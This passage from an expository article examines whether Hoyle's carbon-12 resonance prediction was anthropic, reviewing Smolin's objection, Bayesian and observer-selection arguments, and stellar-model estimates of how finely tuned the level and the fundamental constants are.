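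Another of Leslie's defences is that the order of events matters little. If a sneezing fit had delayed the theorist, a prediction would have become an explanation of something already known, and it seems odd for much to depend on that. This is a reasonable point about how far evidence supports a theory, but it does not help with the carbon case. Everyone agrees that Hoyle's theory came before the decisive experiment, and the dispute is over whether life had anything to do with the theory.

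The looser standard would count too many predictions as anthropic. Kragh's example is the positron, the electron's antiparticle, which Paul Dirac predicted in 1931. If we would not exist without positrons, because the early universe would have developed differently, then Dirac's prediction would be anthropic in effect, even though he derived it from the mathematics of the electron. Kragh would call the positron, and perhaps the carbon level, "anthropically significant", and reserve "anthropic prediction" for cases where life entered the reasoning. For the sake of argument, he also considers the view that history is irrelevant and the only question is whether life needs the level. On that view, the answer depends on how far the level could move before life became impossible.

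### Smolin's objection

The physicist Lee Smolin (2007), in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, ignores Hoyle's motives and examines the logic. Filled in for carbon, his version of the argument is:

1. Life needs a universe with plenty of carbon.
2. Our universe does have plenty of carbon.
3. Given the laws of physics, and given that only stars could have made the carbon, plenty of carbon requires a certain resonance in carbon-12.
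4. Therefore the resonance exists.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3, so deleting the statement about life does not weaken the argument. Intelligent beings with no carbon in their bodies could make the same prediction after looking at the stars. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) adopts this analysis and denies that the prediction was anthropic, even though it treats the resonance as a serious candidate for fine-tuning.

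Smolin also considers what would have happened if Whaling's group had found no level. Physicists would have looked for a mistake in the calculation, another source of carbon, or eventually a flaw in the known laws of physics. Nobody would have concluded that life can do without carbon. That is true, but it proves less than Smolin thinks, because nobody would have concluded that the universe lacks carbon either, and the argument depends on the premise that the universe contains carbon. People keep a premise when they are sure of it, whether or not the argument needs it. A better test is to remove the premise and see whether the prediction still follows, and it does follow without the statement about life.

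Probabilities make the point more precise. Let R be the existence of the resonance, C the fact that carbon is abundant, and L the existence of carbon-based life. Taking the rest of physics as background knowledge, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(R\mid C,L)=P(R\mid C)\,\frac{P(L\mid C,R)}{P(L\mid C)}$$

Once carbon is abundant, life is no more likely because the carbon came through a resonance than if it had come from somewhere else. The fraction is therefore 1, and

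$$P(R\mid C,L)=P(R\mid C)$$

Hoyle knew the abundances of both carbon and oxygen, so he could learn nothing more about the resonance from the fact that life exists. If he had known only the carbon abundance, the existence of life could have added some information, because life also needs oxygen, and the position of the carbon level affects how much oxygen stars leave behind.

Hoyle's premise was more specific than "plenty of carbon". He calculated the resonance's energy from a ratio of carbon to oxygen and a temperature taken from models of red giants, neither of which follows from the fact that we are alive.

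### What could life alone have predicted?

The best reply to Smolin is that life can replace the astronomical evidence for someone who doesn't have it. A physicist who knew the nuclear physics and stellar theory of 1953 but had never seen the spectrum of a star would still know that she existed and that her body contained carbon. Something must have made that carbon, and if the Big Bang could not have, stars probably did. Because the known route is too slow, she should consider a resonance more likely than she did before taking her own existence into account. In symbols, P(R | L) > P(R), even though L adds nothing once C is known. This would be a correct prediction from the existence of an observer.

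It would also be much vaguer than Hoyle's. She could say that carbon-12 probably has a level not far above the energy of beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle, with a spin and parity that let the two combine. She could not say how much carbon the universe contains, and life on one planet does not need much, since carbon makes up well under 1% of the Earth's mass. By the formula in the previous section, raising the level by about 28 keV at 140 million kelvin increases the ratio of carbon destruction to carbon production tenfold. If she allowed a ratio a thousand times larger than the one Hoyle used, the level could lie more than 80 keV higher. Letting the temperature vary would widen the range further. A lower level leaves more carbon and less oxygen, so the need for oxygen would also set a lower limit, but an equally rough one.

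She also couldn't be sure that the level existed. Hoyle wrote in 1965 that without the resonance there would be very little carbon, not that there would be none. Smolin suggests that if the level had been missing, physicists might have turned to an exotic source such as collisions between neutron stars. Hoyle's evidence ruled out far more than our existence does, because a rare source could perhaps supply one lucky planet but would have much more trouble accounting for the carbon in stars generally. Shaviv notes that astronomers have never found a star without any carbon.

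It is also doubtful that the physicist's being alive adds much to the argument, because she is using her body as a sample of carbon, and a lump of coal would have worked just as well.

### When observers matter

If conditions differ across the universe and only some parts contain observers, the existence of carbon, even in a lump of coal, cannot replace the existence of observers in the argument. Hoyle had such a picture in mind in 1965, when he wrote that we can exist only where the nuclear energy levels are correctly placed. In 1975 he speculated that the balance between electromagnetic and nuclear forces, and so the levels, might vary between very distant regions.

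Suppose that the carbon level is suitable in a fraction f of regions. Let p₁ be the chance that a region with a suitable level contains observers, and p₀ the chance for any other region. If all the regions are the same size, the share of inhabited regions that have a suitable level is

$$\frac{f\,p_1}{f\,p_1+(1-f)\,p_0}$$

If only one region in a thousand has a suitable level, but observers are a million times less likely to arise in the others, 99.9% of observers would find the level in the right place, even though such regions are rare in the universe as a whole. Their existence would help to explain why they observe the level where they do. Carter had this kind of anthropic explanation in mind when he proposed his ensemble of universes.

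Assuming a multiverse would not have improved Hoyle's 1953 prediction. Smolin rewrites the first premise of the argument to say that we live in one of many universes with different laws, and that selection guarantees ours has carbon. The rest of the argument stays the same. Hoyle could already observe that our universe has carbon, and the calculation from there gives the same energy whether or not other universes exist. If the experimenters had found no such level, he would still have had to explain how our universe made its carbon.

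Even if the constants of nature vary, observer selection helps explain the resonance only if the variation would spoil it. *Anthropic considerations in nuclear physics* (2014) illustrates this with a hypothetical change in a fundamental parameter. The energies of carbon-12 and of beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle might shift together, keeping the Hoyle state close to the threshold over a wide range of values. Stars would then make carbon in most regions, and observer selection would explain little. If a small change moved the state too far from the threshold, carbon would be plentiful only in unusual regions, and our presence in one of them would need an anthropic explanation.

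## How finely tuned is the carbon resonance?

Physicists measure the tuning of the resonance in two ways. One is to change the energy of the Hoyle state in a model of a star and find how many keV it can shift before the star no longer makes useful amounts of both carbon and oxygen. The other is to calculate the percentage by which a constant of nature would have to change to cause that shift. The percentage is much less certain, because it also depends on a theory of how the constant affects the carbon nucleus.

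### How a star responds

At 100 million kelvin, kT is 8.6 keV. Raising the level by 60 keV therefore cuts the rate of carbon production by a factor of exp(60/8.6), or about 1,000, if the temperature stays the same.

In a real star, the core temperature would rise. Burning helium provides the heat that holds the core up against gravity, so if the burning slows, the core contracts and gets hotter until the burning recovers. The exponential in the rate formula depends on the level's height divided by kT. The extra 60 keV raises that height by 16%, from 379 to 439 keV, so a 16% hotter core returns the exponential to its original value.

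The extra heat also speeds up the conversion of carbon to oxygen. By the standard formula for reactions between charged nuclei, the same 16% rise in temperature makes carbon capture alpha particles roughly 25 times faster. A higher level therefore greatly changes the mix of carbon and oxygen the star leaves behind, with little effect on its power output.

This arithmetic is too crude to give a limit. Many stars burn helium at closer to 200 million kelvin, where a 60 keV shift changes the rate by a factor of about 30 instead of 1,000. They also make carbon in shells around the core and destroy some of it later in their lives. Researchers therefore put the shifted level into full models of stellar evolution.

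If the level were lower, helium would burn in a cooler core, and most of it would stop at carbon. A star is stable only if its burning speeds up as it gets hotter, which requires the level to be at least 3kT, or about 30 keV, above the energy of three alpha particles. A smaller drop, of 287 keV, would already put the level below the energy of beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle, and the two could no longer form it resonantly.

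### How far the level can move

In 1989 Mario Livio and three colleagues changed the energy of the carbon resonance in stellar models. According to *Sensitivity of the C and O production on the 3α rate*, by Schlattl, Heger and colleagues, Livio's group found that medium-sized and massive stars still made considerable amounts of carbon when the resonance was 60 keV higher, but not when it was about 250 keV higher.

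How large a 60 keV shift is depends on what it is compared with. It is less than 1% of the level's 7.65 MeV energy above the ground state, but that energy does not appear in the rate formula. It is 16% of the level's energy above three alpha particles and 21% of its energy above beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle. The physicist Steven Weinberg used the last kind of comparison when he put the margin at 20%. Even that margin looks too small, since the stars still made carbon with a 60 keV shift.

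The best-known claim of fine-tuning comes from Oberhummer, Csótó and Schlattl (2000), in *Stellar Production Rates of Carbon and Its Abundance in the Universe*. They modelled carbon-12 as twelve protons and neutrons in three clusters, and multiplied the nuclear force between these particles by factors from 0.994 to 1.006. Strengthening the force lowered the energy of the level. In their models of stars with 1.3, 5 and 20 times the Sun's mass, changing the nuclear force by more than 0.5%, or the electrical force by more than 4%, reduced the production of either carbon or oxygen by a factor of 30 to 1,000. Schlattl and colleagues put the corresponding shift in the level at about 130 keV, though later papers use 100 keV.

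All three authors also worked on the study by Schlattl and colleagues, which they said had "considerably weakened" their earlier argument. This time they followed massive stars through the supernova. In a star of 25 solar masses, raising the level by 100 keV cut the ejected carbon from 0.34 to 0.02 solar masses, while lowering it by 100 keV cut the oxygen from 3.09 to 0.81. These losses are large but much smaller than a factor of 1,000. They attributed most of the difference to the new code's treatment of convection and its rate for turning carbon into oxygen.

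Their star of 5 solar masses behaved differently. In such a star, flashes in the helium-burning shell help bring carbon to the surface, and the star then sheds it. With the level 100 keV higher, the star still shed about 40% of the usual amount of carbon, but with the level 100 keV lower, the flashes were too weak to bring up any new carbon. This matters because stars of 1 to 8 solar masses may be the main source of carbon, as Oberhummer and colleagues noted.

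The largest survey is by Huang, Adams and Grohs (2018), in *Sensitivity of Carbon and Oxygen Yields to the Triple-Alpha Resonance*, who ran about 2,400 models of stars with 15 to 40 solar masses. They counted a shift as acceptable if the stars ended up with more carbon and oxygen than they started with. For stars with very few heavy elements at birth, the range was −300 to +500 keV for carbon and −300 to +300 keV for oxygen. For stars that began with the Sun's composition, carbon set an upper limit of about +160 keV and oxygen a lower limit of −150 keV. (One of their figure captions puts the carbon limit at +120 keV.)

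Much of the difference between the two ranges comes from the test. The metal-poor stars began with 200 times less heavy material, so a much smaller yield was enough to exceed the starting amount, and Huang and colleagues found that the yields did not depend strongly on the initial composition. A more direct test would use the amount of carbon that life needs, but nobody knows that amount. The Earth has roughly 100 times less carbon relative to oxygen than the Solar System as a whole. If a similar shortage were acceptable everywhere, Huang and colleagues estimate that the level could be up to about 300 keV higher.

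Their survey also found that massive stars make more carbon whenever the level is lower, but the 5-solar-mass star is a reason not to assume the same of all stars.

### How much the constants can change

The 0.5% limit on the nuclear force is hard to interpret because the strength of that force is not a basic constant. It results from the behaviour of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. In *Dependence of the triple-alpha process on the fundamental constants of nature*, Evgeny Epelbaum and colleagues therefore varied two more basic quantities, the average mass of the two lightest quarks and the fine-structure constant (α), which sets the strength of electrical forces. They simulated protons and neutrons on a grid of points in space and calculated how the energies of helium-4, beryllium-8 and the Hoyle state would respond. Allowing the Hoyle state to move by 100 keV, they concluded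 that changes of 2% to 3% in either quantity were unlikely to harm life, and they could not rule out a much larger tolerance.

A 1% increase in the fine-structure constant α raises the level by about 40 keV, so a limit of 100 keV allows a change of 2.5%. Lähde and colleagues updated this to 7.5%, using the 300 keV limit for metal-poor stars.

The quark masses are much harder. If m is the average quark mass, the relation that Lähde and colleagues use comes to

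$$\delta E\approx 68\ \text{MeV}\times\left(0.068-0.572A_s-0.933A_t\right)\times\frac{\delta m}{m}$$

A_s and A_t measure how the attraction between two nucleons (protons or neutrons) changes with the quark masses, for two arrangements of the nucleons' spins. Lähde and colleagues' preferred values, 0.54 and 0.33, come from simulations of the quarks themselves. With these values, the bracket is −0.55, and a 1% increase in the quark masses lowers the level by about 370 keV. Another theoretical method gives 0.50 and −0.12, and the same increase lowers the level by only about 70 keV. For metal-poor stars, the tolerance is 0.8% with the first pair of values and around 5% with the second.

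The choice depends mainly on A_t, and researchers disagree even about its sign. Some groups find that heavier quarks make two nucleons bind more tightly, while another finds that the nucleons then do not bind at all. The simulations behind the preferred values also use quarks much heavier than real ones, so Lähde and colleagues had to interpolate back to the real masses. They call the situation "highly controversial", so it is hard to rely heavily on the 0.8% figure.

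Craig Hogan made a simpler estimate in *Nuclear Astrophysics of Worlds in the String Landscape*. He varied the value of the Higgs field, which sets the masses of the quarks and the electron, and concluded that increasing it by more than about 5% would turn most carbon into oxygen. But by his own formula, a 5% increase raises the level by less than 10 keV. The stellar models suggest that this would do little harm, so his limit is probably too strict for the model he used.

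| Study | Allowed shift in the level | Allowed change in a constant or force |
|---|---|---|
| Livio and colleagues, 1989 | At least +60 keV, but less than about +250 keV | None given |
| Oberhummer and colleagues | About 100 to 130 keV either way | 0.5% in the nuclear force, 4% in the electrical force |
| *Nuclear Astrophysics of Worlds in the String Landscape* | None given | About 5% increase in the Higgs value |
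| *Dependence of the triple-alpha process on the fundamental constants of nature* | 100 keV either way, from earlier stellar models | 2% to 3% in the quark masses or α |
| Huang and colleagues, metal-poor stars | −300 to +300 keV | 7.5% in α, about 0.8% to 5% in the quark masses (both from Lähde and colleagues) |
| Huang and colleagues, stars with the Sun's composition | −150 to +160 keV | About 0.4% decrease in the quark masses, for carbon (from Lähde and colleagues) |

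The stellar models in all these calculations change the energy of the carbon level but keep every other nuclear energy and reaction rate the same, although a real change in a constant would affect them all. Meißner, Metsch and Meyer (2025), in *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life*, say that present computers cannot vary everything together.

They also report tighter limits from the Big Bang. The measured amount of deuterium (hydrogen-2) limits changes in α to 0.8%, and changes in the Higgs value to between −0.07% and −0.02%. But these limits show which values of the constants fit the deuterium we observe, and a universe with slightly different deuterium could still have life. The Higgs range also excludes zero change, which corresponds to our universe, so it must partly reflect a small mismatch between the calculation and the data.

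The same caution applies to the step from carbon to oxygen. The abstract of *Fine-tunings in radiative α-particle capture on 12C at astrophysical energies* (Meißner, Metsch and Meyer, 2026) gives a limit of 0.2% on changes in α. The calculations vary α by at most 0.02%, which already changes the height of one peak in the reaction data by almost a factor of two. The paper does not explain the tenfold difference, so neither figure is safe to quote as the limit. Meißner, Metsch and Meyer also tested only whether the model still matched reaction data from our universe, and did not calculate how much carbon or oxygen a star would make.

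### Is a level near the threshold surprising?

A carbon level at the right energy is less remarkable if the structure of carbon tends to put one there. Hogan, following a suggestion by Weinberg, conjectures that it does. He pictures the Hoyle state as three alpha particles vibrating against one another. If they are only loosely held together, the state's energy should naturally lie a little above that of three separate alpha particles.

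Mario Gattobigio's cluster model in *Hint of universality in α-cluster nuclei* gives the idea some support, because it produces a Hoyle-like state that he did not fit. That state is 20 or 219 keV too low, depending on the range of the force. With the 20 keV shift, stars could still easily make enough carbon and oxygen. With the 219 keV shift, metal-poor stars still could, but stars with the Sun's composition would make too little oxygen. The state disappears if the three-particle force is left out, and the model puts carbon's first excited state more than 1 MeV too high. The model suggests that a level near the threshold is natural, but it cannot explain the level's exact position.

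Beryllium-8 is also very close to its own threshold. Meißner and colleagues report that grid simulations have shown this closeness to be linked to the Hoyle state's, as Weinberg had suspected, so counting the two as independent coincidences would exaggerate the tuning. Despite the link, a 1% change in α still moves the Hoyle state by 40 keV in the same kind of simulation.

Huang and colleagues roughly estimate that a carbon-12 level placed at random would have about one chance in four of being suitable for carbon production, because the low-lying levels are about 3 MeV apart and the widest range they find suitable is 0.8 MeV. They admit that this estimate is too high, because the level also needs the right spin and parity. If stars must also produce oxygen, the range narrows to 0.6 MeV and the chance falls to one in five.

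### Could stars do without the resonance?

If beryllium-8 were stable, stars could build it up from helium and turn it into carbon later, without needing a resonance. Fred Adams and Evan Grohs explored this possibility in *Stellar helium burning in other universes*. Huang and colleagues estimate that changing the fundamental constants by only 1% to 2% would make beryllium-8 stable, and that stopping the triple-alpha process would take a much larger change. This weakens the claim that life depends on the Hoyle resonance.

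The alternative is probably available only when the Hoyle state is lower, though. A stronger nuclear force or a weaker electrical force would bind beryllium-8 more tightly, but either change would also lower the Hoyle state, and massive stars have plenty of carbon when the level is low. Carbon becomes scarce when the level is too high. The changes that raise the level should make beryllium-8 even less stable, so stars would lose the resonance and have no substitute.

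### What design and multiverse arguments can take from the numbers

Hoyle's remark about a "superintellect" belongs to the design argument. According to this argument, a suitable level would be unlikely by chance but expected if somebody chose the laws of physics so that life could exist. The strength of the evidence for design therefore depends on how unlikely the level is by chance. With a probability of one in four, the level can favour design over chance by a factor of four at most, even if a designer would certainly have provided it.

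The odds are different if we start from the quark masses. Huang and colleagues cite a calculation that complex nuclei and hydrogen can both exist only if the Higgs value is between 0.39 and 1.64 times its real value. If every value in that range is equally likely and the quark masses change in proportion, a tolerance of 5% either way gives odds of about one in twelve, and a tolerance of 0.8% gives about one in eighty. The odds therefore run from one in four to one in eighty, depending on which quantity we vary and whose nuclear physics we use. A wider range would make them longer, and other values far from our own might also allow carbon. No physical theory implies that the values are equally likely, so none of these figures is a real probability.

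The multiverse argument depends less on how finely tuned the carbon level is, because observer selection works whether universes with enough carbon are common or rare. A narrower range only leaves more for selection to explain. Hogan, who had a multiverse in mind, thought his results showed that some supposed cases of extreme tuning were not extreme.

The level's sensitivity is not evidence that other universes exist, and the argument still needs a theory of which constants vary and whether they vary together. Linked changes could greatly alter the tolerances. Schlattl and colleagues note that in some theories that unify the forces, a given percentage change in α changes the energy scale of the strong force by 30 to 60 times that percentage. If the quark masses stayed the same, the 7.5% tolerance in α would then shrink to less than 0.2%, even with the more generous limit on the quark masses.
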